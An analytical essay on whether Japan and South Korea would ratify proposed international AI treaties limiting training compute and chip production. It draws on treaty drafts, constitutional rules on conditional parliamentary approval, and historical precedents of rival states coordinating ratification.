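In September 2026, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI models before release and shared reporting of serious incidents. They also wanted United Nations members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Neither Japan nor Korea was on the official list of supporters in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) on 21 September. Other leaders could still add their names, so either country may have joined later. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) lists Japan among the missing AI powers and does not mention Korea. It counts 21 countries rather than 20, probably because Finland's president and prime minister both signed.

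Japan and South Korea could have signed the call while belonging to Pax Silica, since Australia, Singapore, Germany, the Netherlands and Kazakhstan have signed both texts. The call does not mention chips, but it could lead to negotiations on a treaty. Stanciuc reports that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, already has a binding AI convention, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but does not limit chips. Japan, an observer at the Council, helped negotiate the convention and signed it in February 2025. Korea took no part in the negotiations, so as a non-European country it can join only by invitation after the convention has taken effect. The difference therefore comes from Japan's older ties with the Council and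 is not evidence that either country was waiting for the other.

### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

The most detailed proposal that covers chips comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give a full draft in 15 articles, but acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

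Under the draft, governments would ban any training run above 10<sup>24</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that many to train its V3 model. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips would have to keep their chips at declared sites open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover every supercomputer in Japan and Korea.

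The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and each could veto its decisions. The council could later admit other states, and Scher and colleagues suggest those with "specific leverage over AI development". That describes Japan and Korea well, but the draft does not guarantee either a seat.

Several provisions would affect chip companies directly. The first column below comes from the draft, and the other two are inferences from what each country makes.

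| Provision | Effect in Japan | Effect in Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors track AI chips from the factory onwards, including HBM | Inspections of any HBM production | Inspections of SK hynix and Samsung plants |
| Washington and Beijing must both approve each sale of AI chipmaking equipment, even between members | Toolmakers wait for approval or lose orders | Memory makers wait for new tools |
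| The council may cap yearly output of AI chips | Somewhat lower sales of tools and materials | Lower sales of HBM |
| Governments monitor or ban research into better AI chips and their components | Limits on new tools and possibly new resists | Limits on the next generations of HBM |
| Members normally refuse to sell AI chips and chipmaking equipment to non-members | Loss of some foreign customers | Loss of some foreign customers |

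Korea would probably lose more than Japan from a cap on output. HBM goes mainly into AI processors, whereas Japanese photoresist and coating tools also serve factories that make chips for phones and cars. The draft leaves trade between members in non-AI chips and equipment unrestricted. A limit on research could instead favor Korea by helping to preserve its lead in HBM. Japan is further behind in making advanced processors, and its government is backing a new company, Rapidus, to catch up.

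Korean firms could also lose business to a plant in Japan if Korea joined much earlier. Inspectors would halt AI chip production at any factory they could not yet monitor properly. If they halted production at an SK hynix plant while Japan was still outside the agreement, Micron's factory in Hiroshima could compete for the orders. If Japan joined first, Korean toolmakers could sell to customers that Tokyo Electron had to refuse. Both countries would therefore have commercial reasons to want the other to join at about the same time, even without the 2019 dispute.

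### What the companies would have to disclose

An earlier MIRI study, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), found that most of the technical methods for checking compliance still needed years of research. In the meantime, inspectors could do much of the checking by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Data centres could also record the computations their chips ran, and a trusted outside facility could rerun some of them to check the records. A treaty that took effect soon would therefore rely heavily on physical access, which tends to worry companies with secrets to protect.

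Korean memory makers would have more reason to fear disclosure to the United States and China than to Japan. The draft includes duties to protect commercial secrets, but its technical body would have to give Washington and Beijing everything it learned about compliance, unfiltered. Japan would have no similar right. SK hynix's American and Chinese competitors, Micron and CXMT, would like to know how it stacks its chips. Japanese toolmakers and materials firms would have the same worry about their own processes, since the technical body would also monitor "key inputs" to chip production.

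The United States and China would also gain power over trade between Japan and Korea. If SK hynix wanted a Japanese machine for HBM production, both would have to approve it after judging whether Korea might divert the machine or leave the agreement. Japan could still require its own export licence, so a Korean factory that now depends on METI's approval would need approval from three governments.

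The draft's rules on sales cover chips and equipment but not photoresist. No article requires members to sell anything to each other, so Japan could put photoresist for Korea back under individual licences the day after both countries ratified. Korea could raise a concern under Article XI, which gives the other government 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to provide clarification. That would be much faster than the WTO case, but the procedure covers only the implementation of the agreement, and Japan could argue that a national licensing rule on chemicals is unrelated to the agreement.

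### Changing the text and leaving

Members of both parliaments would have good reason to read the articles on amendment and withdrawal before worrying about the other country. Under Article XIV, the Executive Council can amend the agreement by consensus, and the change takes effect for all parties. Unless Japan and Korea had seats on the council, the United States and China could change Japanese and Korean obligations without another vote in either parliament, which legislators in any democracy would find hard to accept.

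A different version of the draft, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives smaller countries more say. It appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. In this version, the council has 15 seats. Five go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the parties elect the other ten with attention to geographic balance. Any member can block an amendment. Japan and Korea would keep control over changes to their obligations, although they might compete for the same Asian seats.

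Under either version, a country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. For Korea, this could mean giving up the factories that produce one of its main exports. The National Assembly therefore could not plan to approve the treaty first and control Japan's behaviour later by threatening to leave, as the Korean government tried to do with GSOMIA. This makes it more important to settle any doubts before ratification.

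### A smaller agreement among the suppliers

The other proposal asks for much less. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests a Secure Chips Agreement based on the existing American-led export controls. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met international safety standards. A new agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would develop the standards and help monitor compliance. Belfield thinks this agency would probably exclude China at first.

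Belfield describes four phases:

- Chip companies give each advanced AI chip a unique identity and report transfers to a registry.
- Suppliers record who is responsible for each chip at every stage, and auditors make random checks from factories to data centres.
- Manufacturers add hardware features, such as a way to confirm a chip's location or switch it off remotely.
- Members withhold chips from countries that do not meet the agency's standards.

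The early phases would hardly affect Japanese or Korean companies. A minimal registry could work with reports from just six firms: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The controls would apply to less than 1 percent of high-end chips and to the most advanced equipment for making them. Belfield does not propose a cap on production or a ban on research into better chips.

Later phases would be more sensitive because someone would have to judge whether a country's controls were good enough. In 2019 METI alone made that judgement about Korea, and it never published its evidence. A decision by an international agency would be easier to accept if the agency told the country what was wrong and members could not override the finding. Belfield leaves some of this open. The agency would "help monitor compliance", but member states could reassess a country that improved. Korean negotiators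 would probably want a clearer rule on who decides.

Japan has already had concerns about hydrogen fluoride that Korean companies apparently sent on to their factories in China. If China stayed outside a Secure Chips Agreement, Japanese officials would want to know how Korea tracked the equipment and components its companies sent there. Supply-chain audits could show this, though Belfield designed them mainly to follow finished AI chips.

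### Whether both countries would have to ratify

The 15 articles in the MIRI draft don't specify which countries must ratify the treaty before it takes effect, although several deadlines run from that date. Scher and colleagues regard the United States and China as essential and expect nearly all other countries to follow, with economic sanctions for some that do not. Under that plan, the treaty could start without Japan and Korea. Its members would still have trouble tracking HBM without Korea's cooperation, but if Korea stayed out, it would struggle to buy Dutch, American or Japanese equipment from countries that had joined. Korea could soon lose more by waiting for Japan than by joining without it.

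Japan and Korea would have much more power over Belfield's agreement. Belfield says it needs only a small group and lists the companies' home countries as the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. He sets no ratification rule, but if one supplier country stayed out, it could undermine the controls the others had accepted. Each of the five could therefore hold up the agreement and has a reason to ask whether the rest will join. The Diet and the National Assembly would be more likely to consider each other's votes here than under a treaty that Washington and Beijing had already put into effect.

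### An illustrative calculation

A simple example separates the fear that the neighbour will not join from the fear that it will join and cheat. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any data on Japan or Korea. Suppose that a parliament values joint membership at 3, that joining alone costs its country 6, and that staying out is worth 0. If p is the chance that the neighbour joins, then:

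value of ratifying = 3p − 6(1 − p) = 9p − 6

Ratifying is better than staying out only if p, the chance that the other country ratifies, is above 6/(3 + 6), or about 67 percent. If each parliament puts that chance at 50 percent, both stay out, even though both would prefer a treaty that includes the other. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side would cooperate if it were sure enough that the other would.

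Now suppose the treaty binds neither country until both have ratified. This removes nearly all of the reason to wait, because a parliament that ratifies first no longer risks losing 6. It may still lose a little, say 0.2, by preparing new laws or giving up some bargaining power. Ratifying is then worth 3p − 0.2(1 − p), so the parliament should go ahead if p is above 0.2/3.2, or about 6 percent.

The result changes if the neighbour might join and then break the rules. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that it complies, and that its cheating would harm the country as much as joining alone would. Membership is then worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6, or −0.6. The parliament should refuse however likely the neighbour is to ratify, because the clause guarantees only that the neighbour has joined.

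Changing one assumption at a time shows which provisions would help:

| Situation | Ratify if the chance of the neighbour joining is above |
|---|---|
| Treaty binds each country separately | 67% |
| Same, but staying out costs 3 | 33% |
| Treaty binds only once both ratify, and the neighbour is certain to comply | 6% |
| Same, but the neighbour complies with a probability of 80% | 14% |
| Same, but the probability is 60% | Never |
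| Probability of 60%, but inspectors limit the loss from cheating to 2 | 17% |

The last row matters most for a parliament that distrusts its neighbour. Early detection makes membership worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2, or 1.0, even though the neighbour is no more honest than before. But detection limits the loss only if the injured country can respond, for example by suspending its own obligations or getting a quick ruling. The MIRI draft provides for inspections, but it makes the consequences of leaving so severe that a member might have to accept a good deal of cheating by others. Any member can ask for an inspection at short notice, but Washington and Beijing must both approve it.

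The example is too simple in at least one way, because it assumes that a country gains nothing by staying out while its neighbour joins. Micron's Hiroshima plant or a Korean toolmaker might gain customers in that case. If that gain were larger than the value of joint membership, each country would prefer to let the other join alone. A treaty that bound neither country until both had ratified would remove this temptation too, since the rules would never apply to only one of them.

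### The fear that 2019 supports

The 2019 dispute mainly supports the fear about how a country will behave after it joins an agreement. Japan and Korea already belonged to the WTO and the four main export control regimes, and each accused the other of behaving badly as a member.

A legislator who drew on that experience would gain little from waiting for the other parliament. If the Assembly waited for the Diet to approve an AI treaty, it would learn that Japan had accepted the text, but not how METI would use its licensing powers. The Diet would not learn from an Assembly vote whether Korean inspectors would catch an illegal export. The Diet could get more reassurance from regular audits, and the Assembly from advance notice of licence changes and a duty to share the evidence behind them.

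Inspections under the MIRI draft would largely address Japan's complaint about Korean enforcement, at least for AI chips and the equipment that makes them. The draft would do much less to address Korea's complaint that Japan had misused its licensing powers, because it restricts sales but does not guarantee any. Korea's National Assembly would therefore have more reason than Japan to ask for changes to the text, and Japan might mistake those requests for delaying tactics.

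No ratification was pending between Japan and Korea in July 2019, so the dispute cannot show that the fear of joining alone is unimportant. A treaty that closed factories or stopped research would also put much more at stake than the trade agreements the two countries have ratified since. Members might then want both the neighbour's ratification and some protection against its later conduct. But the 2019 dispute is evidence about cheating, which does not support a claim that one country should wait for the other's vote before joining.

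### Whether Washington would matter more

A rival view is that neither parliament would pay much attention to the other, because both would follow the United States. Much evidence supports this. American pressure helped bring Korea into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keep it in GSOMIA. Japan tightened its controls on chipmaking equipment after a reported deal with Washington. Belfield attributes allied support for American chip controls partly to alliance politics, and both countries signed on to Pax Silica at the American ceremony that began it.

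The United States could also change the calculation by ratifying a treaty and pressing its allies to do the same, since Japan and South Korea could then each expect the other to ratify. A parliament that put the chance of that at 90 percent would be well above the 67 percent threshold, even without a clause linking the two ratifications. If the United States stayed out, neither country seems likely to limit its own chip industry just because the other had. Legislators in Tokyo and Seoul might reasonably watch the US Senate more closely than each other.

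Japan and Korea might not do everything Washington asked. In *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*, Lee (2026) argues that American plans depend on Korean chipmakers, and mentions a possible SK hynix investment of $45 billion in New York. It is an opinion piece, but Korea's share of the HBM market gives the argument some force. If Washington needs Korea, Korea could ask for something in return, perhaps guaranteed supplies of Japanese photoresist. Washington is currently promoting AI growth over strict regulation, so its influence would work against a treaty limiting chips unless its policy changed.

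The United States has had more success getting the two countries to join agreements than controlling how they treat each other afterwards. Japan kept requiring individual licences for two of the three materials for more than three years after the GSOMIA bargain, and the United States opposed a WTO ruling on them. A Korean legislator could therefore expect the United States to bring Japan into an AI treaty but doubt that it would help Korea if Japan restricted photoresist again.

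## How a parliament can tie its approval to another state's

A member of Japan's Diet or South Korea's National Assembly who wanted the other country to ratify an AI treaty first would need a legal way to make approval depend on that. Neither constitution expressly provides one, and lawyers in both countries disagree about how far a parliament can attach conditions to its approval. Greece and Turkey, Argentina and Brazil, and several other pairs of states that distrusted each other have faced the same problem, but mostly their governments handled it, not their parliaments.

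### Which agreements reach a vote

Article 73 of Japan's constitution lets the cabinet conclude treaties but requires the Diet's approval beforehand or, "depending on circumstances", afterwards, according to the text in the NUS Centre for International Law's *Compilation of provisions on treaty practice* (2012). Under Article 61, which applies the budget rule to treaties, the lower house's vote becomes the Diet's decision if the upper house disagrees and a joint committee cannot settle the matter, or if the upper house does not act within 30 days. The Diet approved Japan's revised security treaty with the United States under this rule in June 1960, without an upper-house vote.

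The constitution does not define which agreements need approval. The working rule comes from Foreign Minister Masayoshi Ohira's statement to the lower house's foreign affairs committee (1974). Ebara's study of the rule's origins, *日本国憲法の国会承認条約の範囲をめぐる政府見解の源流に関する一考察*, notes that accounts of the government's position almost always cite it. Ohira listed three kinds of agreement that must go to the Diet:

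- agreements that require new laws or oblige Japan to keep existing ones
- agreements that commit more money than the budget or existing law allows
- politically important agreements about basic relations between states, which for that reason need ratification to take effect

The government can conclude other agreements without the Diet's approval if it can carry them out under existing laws, budgets and approved treaties. Most agreements meet this condition. *条約再論* (Kai, 2016), an article on treaties in Japanese constitutional law, cites an estimate that only 20 to 30 of about 300 international agreements a year go to the Diet.

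The MIRI draft would certainly need a Diet vote, because Japan would have to pass laws to ban large training runs and let foreign inspectors into private factories. The early phases of Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement might not need one. If METI could collect the necessary records under the foreign trade law, the cabinet could treat the agreement as an administrative arrangement, much as it did with GSOMIA. Diet members who distrusted Korea would then have no vote with which to block the agreement.

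Ohira's statement is also relevant to changes made after a vote. In 1973, the committee had debated a nuclear agreement under which Japan and the United States could change Japan's quota of enriched uranium by exchanging notes. The government promised to report any such change to the committee's directors. An AI treaty might leave its limits on computing power to a technical annex. The Diet could then approve one limit and later receive a report that the governments had agreed on another, so before voting, members who cared about the limit would need to settle who could change it.

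Korea's constitution is more specific. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* gives the Assembly the right to consent to several kinds of treaty, including those on mutual security, trade, restrictions on sovereignty, heavy financial burdens and matters that need legislation. A treaty with inspections and production limits would fit at least two of these. The NUS Centre for International Law records that, under Article 6, a treaty has the same effect as domestic law once Korea has concluded and promulgated it. According to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Assembly gives its consent after signature, so members normally see a finished text.

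Koreans still argue about which agreements need the Assembly's consent. The government did not seek it before the United States deployed its THAAD missile defence system in Korea in 2017, treating the deployment as covered by existing agreements. Na reports in *The 'Treaty Ratification Consent Right' in a Difficult Position* that the Assembly's foreign affairs committee later discussed a bill to strengthen its control over treaties. Supporters hoped the bill would prevent disputes like the one over THAAD, but the government called it an "excessive restriction" on the president's power.

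### Whether approval can carry a condition

The Japanese government holds that the Diet votes on whether to approve the conclusion of a treaty, not on the treaty itself. That leaves little room for amendments. Kai describes three theories of what the Diet is doing when it approves:

- The Diet and the cabinet conclude the treaty together.
- The Diet has only a veto, which it must use on the whole treaty or not at all.
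- The Diet exercises democratic control over a power that belongs to the cabinet.

Kai thinks the government has in effect adopted the veto theory, which he rejects as too rigid. He prefers the theory of democratic control, under which the Diet can attach terms to its approval as long as the cabinet could lawfully act on them when it ratifies.

The effect of a conditional approval depends on the kind of treaty. In a treaty between two countries, the Diet can ask for any change, but the other country has to agree. If it refuses, the conditional approval amounts to a rejection. If it agrees but wants something in return, the Diet has to vote again on the new concession. The original approval remains valid only if the revised text makes no changes beyond those the Diet asked for.

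No single government can reopen the text of a treaty among many countries, so a demand for amendment counts as a rejection. The Diet can still ask the cabinet to declare how Japan understands an ambiguous phrase. It can also withhold approval from a separable part of the treaty if the cabinet can exclude that part with a reservation, a statement that a provision will not apply to Japan. Many arms control treaties forbid reservations, and an AI treaty probably would too.

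These limits apply to the treaty's text, which would not change if the Diet made its approval conditional on Korea depositing its instrument of ratification first. Japan's cabinet can already choose when to ratify, so under Kai's theory the Diet should be able to tell it to wait. Under the government's theory, the cabinet could accept the approval and treat the condition as political advice. This is an inference, since Kai discusses amendments and reservations but not timing.

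Korean lawyers similarly disagree about whether the Assembly can give "amended consent". Opponents argue that Article 73 of Korea's constitution lets the president conclude and ratify treaties, and that the other country has agreed only to the text it signed. Supporters reply that if the Assembly can refuse the whole treaty, it can also accept it with conditions. The opponents' argument is persuasive against rewriting a treaty but much weaker against a condition on timing, because the other country would still get the text it signed.

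A parliament would also have to make its condition known abroad. If the Japanese cabinet ignored a Diet condition and deposited its instrument of ratification, other countries could probably still hold Japan to the treaty. Under Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state can use a breach of its own procedure to escape a treaty only if the breach was obvious to others and concerned a fundamental rule. Kai doubts that a lack of Diet approval would usually meet this test, because outsiders cannot easily tell which agreements need it. He recommends that Japanese negotiators tell the other side when the Diet must vote. They would have even more reason to do so if the vote came with a condition.

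Careless wording could make ratification impossible. If the Diet lets the cabinet deposit Japan's instrument of ratification only after Korea has deposited its own, and the Assembly lets the president deposit Korea's only after Japan has, neither country can go first. If each parliament instead requires the other country to deposit no later than its own country does, both can ratify, but only by depositing on the same day.

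### Four ways to wait, by legal force

| Method | Effect in law | Who can end the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Formal condition on approval | Forbids ratification until the other country acts, if national law recognises the condition | Parliament, or the other country by acting |
| Delay in committee | Leaves the government without the approval it needs | Parliament |
| Government holds back its instrument | Keeps the country out of the treaty but obliges nobody to wait | Government |
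| Non-binding resolution | None | Government, by ignoring it |

A formal condition is strongest where the law plainly allows it. The US Senate regularly attaches conditions to treaties. Its 1997 resolution on the Chemical Weapons Convention makes its conditions "binding upon the President", according to *U.S. Senate's Conditions to Ratification of the CWC* (1997) on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Neither the Diet nor the Assembly has such a clear power.

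Delay avoids that legal doubt because a government that needs parliamentary approval cannot properly ratify without it. In Japan, the 30-day rule stops the upper house from holding up a treaty for long. Only the lower house can do that, and the prime minister normally has a majority there, so a long delay would usually mean that the governing parties were hesitating. In Korea, the opposition may control the Assembly, as it did under President Yoon in 2023.

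Korea's free trade agreement with the United States shows how one legislature can wait for another to act first. The two governments signed it in June 2007, and the Assembly's trade committee approved it in April 2009. Opposition members argued against proceeding before the US Congress acted, partly because the United States might demand changes. It did demand them, and in December 2010 the governments agreed on new terms that mostly helped American carmakers. Congress approved the agreement on 12 October 2011 and the Assembly on 22 November. Many Korean opponents disliked the agreement itself, so waiting for Congress was only part of the reason for the delay. Still, the renegotiation supported the argument for letting the other legislature go first, and that argument is already familiar in Seoul.

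A government can also wait after its parliament has approved a treaty. When Japan joined the Antarctic Treaty, the Diet approved it on 15 July 1960, the cabinet ratified it on 29 July, and Japan deposited its instrument of ratification on 4 August, according to Yuhikaku's treaty collection. The cabinet could have held the instrument for much longer. This is the easiest way to coordinate with another country, but it would do little to reassure a suspicious legislator, because a new minister could deposit the instrument immediately.

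A non-binding resolution can still affect whether a treaty is ratified. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution on greenhouse gas agreements, recorded in Voteview's *105th Congress > Senate > Vote 205* (1997). It advised the government not to sign a climate agreement that set limits for rich countries without new commitments from developing ones. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol anyway in 1998, but never sent it to the Senate. The resolution worked because the same senators would have had to approve the treaty. If the Diet or the Assembly attached a similar resolution to its approval of an AI treaty, it would lack that leverage because it would already have approved the treaty.

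### What other suspicious states have done

| Case | Who set the link | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greece and Turkey, mine ban | Both governments | Joint entry in 2004 |
| Argentina and Brazil, nuclear inspections | Both governments | Joint entry in 1994 |
| Egypt and Israel, chemical weapons convention | Egypt's government | Stalemate |
| US Senate, chemical weapons convention | Some senators | The Senate dropped the link, and the United States joined before Russia |

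#### Greece and Turkey

Greece and Turkey are the closest match for Japan and Korea because they are both US allies and have long quarrelled over islands and sea boundaries. Greece signed the convention banning anti-personnel mines in December 1997. Turkey stayed out because of its security situation, according to the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Press releases regarding anti-personnel land mines* (2002). Greece then put off ratification, and a campaigner quoted by the Hellenic Communication Service called Turkey's absence the main reason.

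On 6 April 2001, the foreign ministers of Turkey and Greece, Cem and Papandreou, announced in *Joint statement by Mr Ismail Cem the Minister of Foreign Affairs* that their countries would simultaneously start their domestic procedures for joining the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention and would deposit their instruments together. Greece's parliament approved the convention first, in 2002. This carried little risk because the Greek government would not deposit its instrument until Turkey was ready. Turkey (2003) told the convention's members that it had finished its own procedure on 15 April 2003. It waited more than five months to deposit its instrument, which it did together with Greece on 25 September, according to the Permanent Mission of Greece in Geneva's *Disarmament*. The convention bound Greece from 1 March 2004, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Greece*, and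 Turkey from the same day.

The link between Greece's and Turkey's approvals of the mine treaty worked because the two governments agreed on it before either parliament voted. But it guaranteed only that both countries would join. Members had four years to destroy their stocks of mines, and both countries missed the deadline in 2008. Mines were also easier to give up than AI chips, because neither country had an export industry that depended on them, as Korea has in memory chips.

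#### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil each suspected that the other's nuclear programme might be aimed at a bomb, and neither had accepted full international inspections. In July 1991 the two governments agreed to set up a joint agency, ABACC, that sends Brazilian inspectors to Argentine plants and Argentine inspectors to Brazilian ones. That December, they signed a wider agreement with ABACC and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which would take effect only once both countries had told the IAEA that they had completed their domestic procedures.

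Argentina's Congress approved the wider agreement in 1992, but Brazil's took until February 1994. The agreement took effect for both countries on 4 March 1994. Argentina's Congress did not have to attach a condition, because the entry-into-force clause already ensured that the agreement would not bind Argentina before it bound Brazil. Brazil's delay therefore kept international inspectors from starting full inspections in either country, although the joint agency could work in the meantime.

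The Argentine and Brazilian approach went further than the Greek and Turkish one because it also dealt with cheating, by letting each country's experts inspect the other's plants. A similar arrangement for chips could let Korean officials examine Japanese licensing records and Japanese officials check where Korean firms sent restricted goods. Korean memory makers would probably object to Japanese inspectors on their production lines, so inspections might have to be limited to warehouses and customs records.

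#### Egypt and Israel

Egypt has refused to sign the chemical weapons convention unless Israel joins the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, signed the convention in 1993 but has not ratified it. Egypt's demand has not brought either country closer to joining the convention in more than thirty years.

Egypt's government set this condition alone, and it concerns a different treaty and a different weapon from the ones Egypt is being asked to sign and give up. To meet it, Israel would have to give up something it considers far more valuable than Egypt's signature. Korea's National Assembly would make a similar mistake if it approved an AI treaty only on condition that Japanese companies paid forced labourers, since Japan might rather go without Korea's ratification than meet that condition.

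Egypt once made a similar demand. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but held back ratification for years while Israel stayed out. It ratified without Israel in 1981, when it wanted to buy nuclear power stations. A state can therefore drop its condition before the other side meets it, if the disadvantages of staying out become too great.

#### The US Senate in 1997

The best record of legislators debating such a condition comes from the US Senate. According to the Congressional Record (1996), senators in September 1996 expected an amendment that would have stopped the president from depositing the US instrument of ratification for the Chemical Weapons Convention until Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria had ratified it. The Clinton administration had the vote on the convention postponed. The convention came back to the Senate the next April. In his *Statement on the Senate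 Decision* (1997), Clinton welcomed an agreement to hold the vote. The two sides had agreed on 28 conditions and left another five for the Senate to decide.

Two of the disputed conditions depended on other countries, as the draft resolution in the Congressional Record (1997) shows. Condition 30 required the president to certify that countries with offensive chemical weapons programmes had joined the convention, and it added China to the 1996 list. Condition 29 required Russia to have deposited its instrument of ratification and to be complying with the convention. Russia also had to be making "reasonable progress" on an earlier agreement to destroy its stocks and to have settled old disputes to US satisfaction.

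Condition 29 thus combined a fact that anyone could check with several judgements that only Washington could make. Russia could have ratified and still not known whether it had done enough, the same difficulty Korea had with METI in 2020. In the debate recorded in the Congressional Record, one senator called it a "killer condition", arguing that it would leave the American decision to hardliners in the Duma, Russia's lower house, and give Russia an excuse not to ratify. A senator on the other side argued that the conditions would give American forces real protection, and that removing them would be the "killer" step because it would make him reconsider his support.

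The Senate removed Condition 30 by 71 votes to 29. ProPublica's *Senate Vote 46* shows that all 45 Democrats and 26 of the 55 Republicans voted to strike it. The Senate also removed the condition on Russia. It then approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 to 26 with the 28 agreed conditions, according to Clinton's *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997).

The next day the Duma postponed its own decision, citing "very difficult economic conditions", RFE/RL (1997) reported. Russia still ratified that November, as did Iran, though supporters of Condition 29 could have taken the postponement as proof that the United States should have waited. The American decision clearly did not stop either country from ratifying, but nobody can show that it persuaded them. Condition 30 would have had a much worse result, because North Korea has never joined and the United States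 would still be waiting.

South Korea had far more reason than the United States to fear North Korean chemical weapons, but it deposited its instrument of ratification on 28 April 1997, the day before the convention took effect, without waiting for the North. The convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries outside it, which made staying out costly for a country with a large chemical industry. The MIRI draft would similarly restrict trade in AI chips with countries outside the treaty.

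The conditions that the Senate kept are a better model for a suspicious parliament. If another member breaks the convention, Condition 13 requires the president to report to the Senate, seek an inspection and a high-level meeting, and press for sanctions. If the breach continues for a year, he must ask the Senate whether it still supports membership. Condition 18 stops inspectors from sending American samples to foreign laboratories, and Condition 16 sets out what happens if they leak business secrets. The Assembly could ask for similar conditions on photoresist licences and HBM designs, none of which would require Japan to ratify first.

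The Senate also refused to let Russia use the same tactic. In Condition 14, it told the president not to accept any Russian attempt to make Russia's ratification depend on American money. Members of the Diet or the Assembly should expect the same response, since a neighbour may well resent their conditions even if it sets its own.

### Treaty clauses that could replace a condition

Negotiators could give both parliaments most of the protection they want by writing the link between the two approvals into the treaty. Members would then vote on a text that already guaranteed that link, and nobody would have to argue about the constitutional limits of conditional approval.

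#### Naming both countries

The simplest clause would keep the treaty from binding anyone until certain countries, including Japan and Korea, have ratified it. The Antarctic Treaty required ratification by all 12 signatories. It took effect on 23 June 1961, less than 19 months after the signing, when Argentina, Australia and Chile deposited their instruments of ratification. Argentina and Chile had rival claims to the same part of Antarctica, so the clause protected each from being bound without the other.

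The same idea has failed badly in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which cannot take effect until 44 named countries with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. It is still not in force because the United States, China, India, North Korea and several others have not ratified. Japan and South Korea, which are also on the list, ratified in July 1997 and September 1999, so both have accepted a treaty that gave each of them a veto. Neither had much reason to watch the other, because dozens of other countries could also have blocked the treaty.

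Each extra country named in the clause adds another possible veto. If each of the five supplier countries in Belfield's proposal has a 90 percent chance of ratifying, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all five ratify is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 percent. For Japan and Korea alone, it would be 81 percent. The clause could also make each country more likely to ratify, since it removes the risk of joining alone, as in the worked example of the two parliaments. If it raised each country's chance from 50 to 80 percent, the chance that both would join would rise from 25 to 64 percent. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why naming works better for a few countries that want the treaty than for a long list that includes reluctant ones.

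A state with a veto can also use it to seek concessions in other disputes. Korea could demand guaranteed supplies of photoresist before it ratified, and Japan could demand a final settlement of the forced-labour cases. Domestic groups would gain the same power. If a treaty named Korea as a state that had to ratify, a lobby as influential as the farmers who stopped Korea's CPTPP application could block the treaty for every other country.

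The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, offers a way to limit the damage. By default, it bound a country only once every state in the region had joined and several other requirements had been met, but each country could waive those requirements for itself. Most did, and the treaty took effect among them in the late 1960s. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver and stayed unbound until 1994. An AI treaty could likewise set a deadline of, say, two years, after which it would take effect among the countries that had ratified it, even without Japan or Korea.

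#### Linking only the pair

Negotiators could also let the treaty take effect without either Japan or Korea, as RCEP could have, but provide that it binds both on the same day. If one delayed ratification, only the other would have to wait. This would suit a treaty led by Washington and Beijing, whose other members would not want to wait for Japan and Korea.

The country that had ratified would suffer from its neighbour's delay. If the Diet approved the treaty and South Korea's National Assembly did not, Japan would remain a non-member, and members might refuse to sell it AI chips. A time limit would help here too, for example by letting the country that was ready join alone after a year.

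#### Depositing together

A promise to deposit ratifications at the same time needs even less from other countries. Japan and Korea could make it in a joint statement after the text was final, as Greece and Turkey did, and each parliament could take it into account before voting. Japan and Korea have some practice at this. They exchanged ratifications in Seoul in 1965 and timed their export control decisions for the same day in March 2023.

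The promise would be only political unless the governments put it in a binding agreement, but a country that broke it by depositing its ratification early would mainly put itself at risk. The greater danger is that one government would never be ready, so the statement should name a date after which the other is free to go ahead alone.

#### Leaving together

An exit clause covers what happens after a treaty takes effect. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited the battleships of five powers including Japan, took effect only when all five had deposited their ratifications. Under its exit clause, notice from any one power would end the treaty for all five. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the limits expired for everyone two years later. The clause meant that no country had to keep its fleet small while a rival built freely, but it also allowed one government to end the whole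 treaty.

A narrower clause could let either Japan or Korea leave an AI treaty if the other left, with both departures taking effect on the same day. The treaty would otherwise stay in force. The MIRI draft's harsh terms for leaving would make this right of little use, so negotiators would have to soften them for a country that left only because its neighbour had.

Japan and Korea may also need a remedy for harmful conduct by a country that stays in the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention, a country particularly affected by a serious breach can suspend the treaty between itself and the country that broke it. This would help Korea against a sudden Japanese licensing rule on photoresist only if the treaty covered such rules. If it did, a clause could let Korea respond to a breach by suspending specified obligations towards Japan, without leaving the treaty or stopping inspections for everyone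 else.
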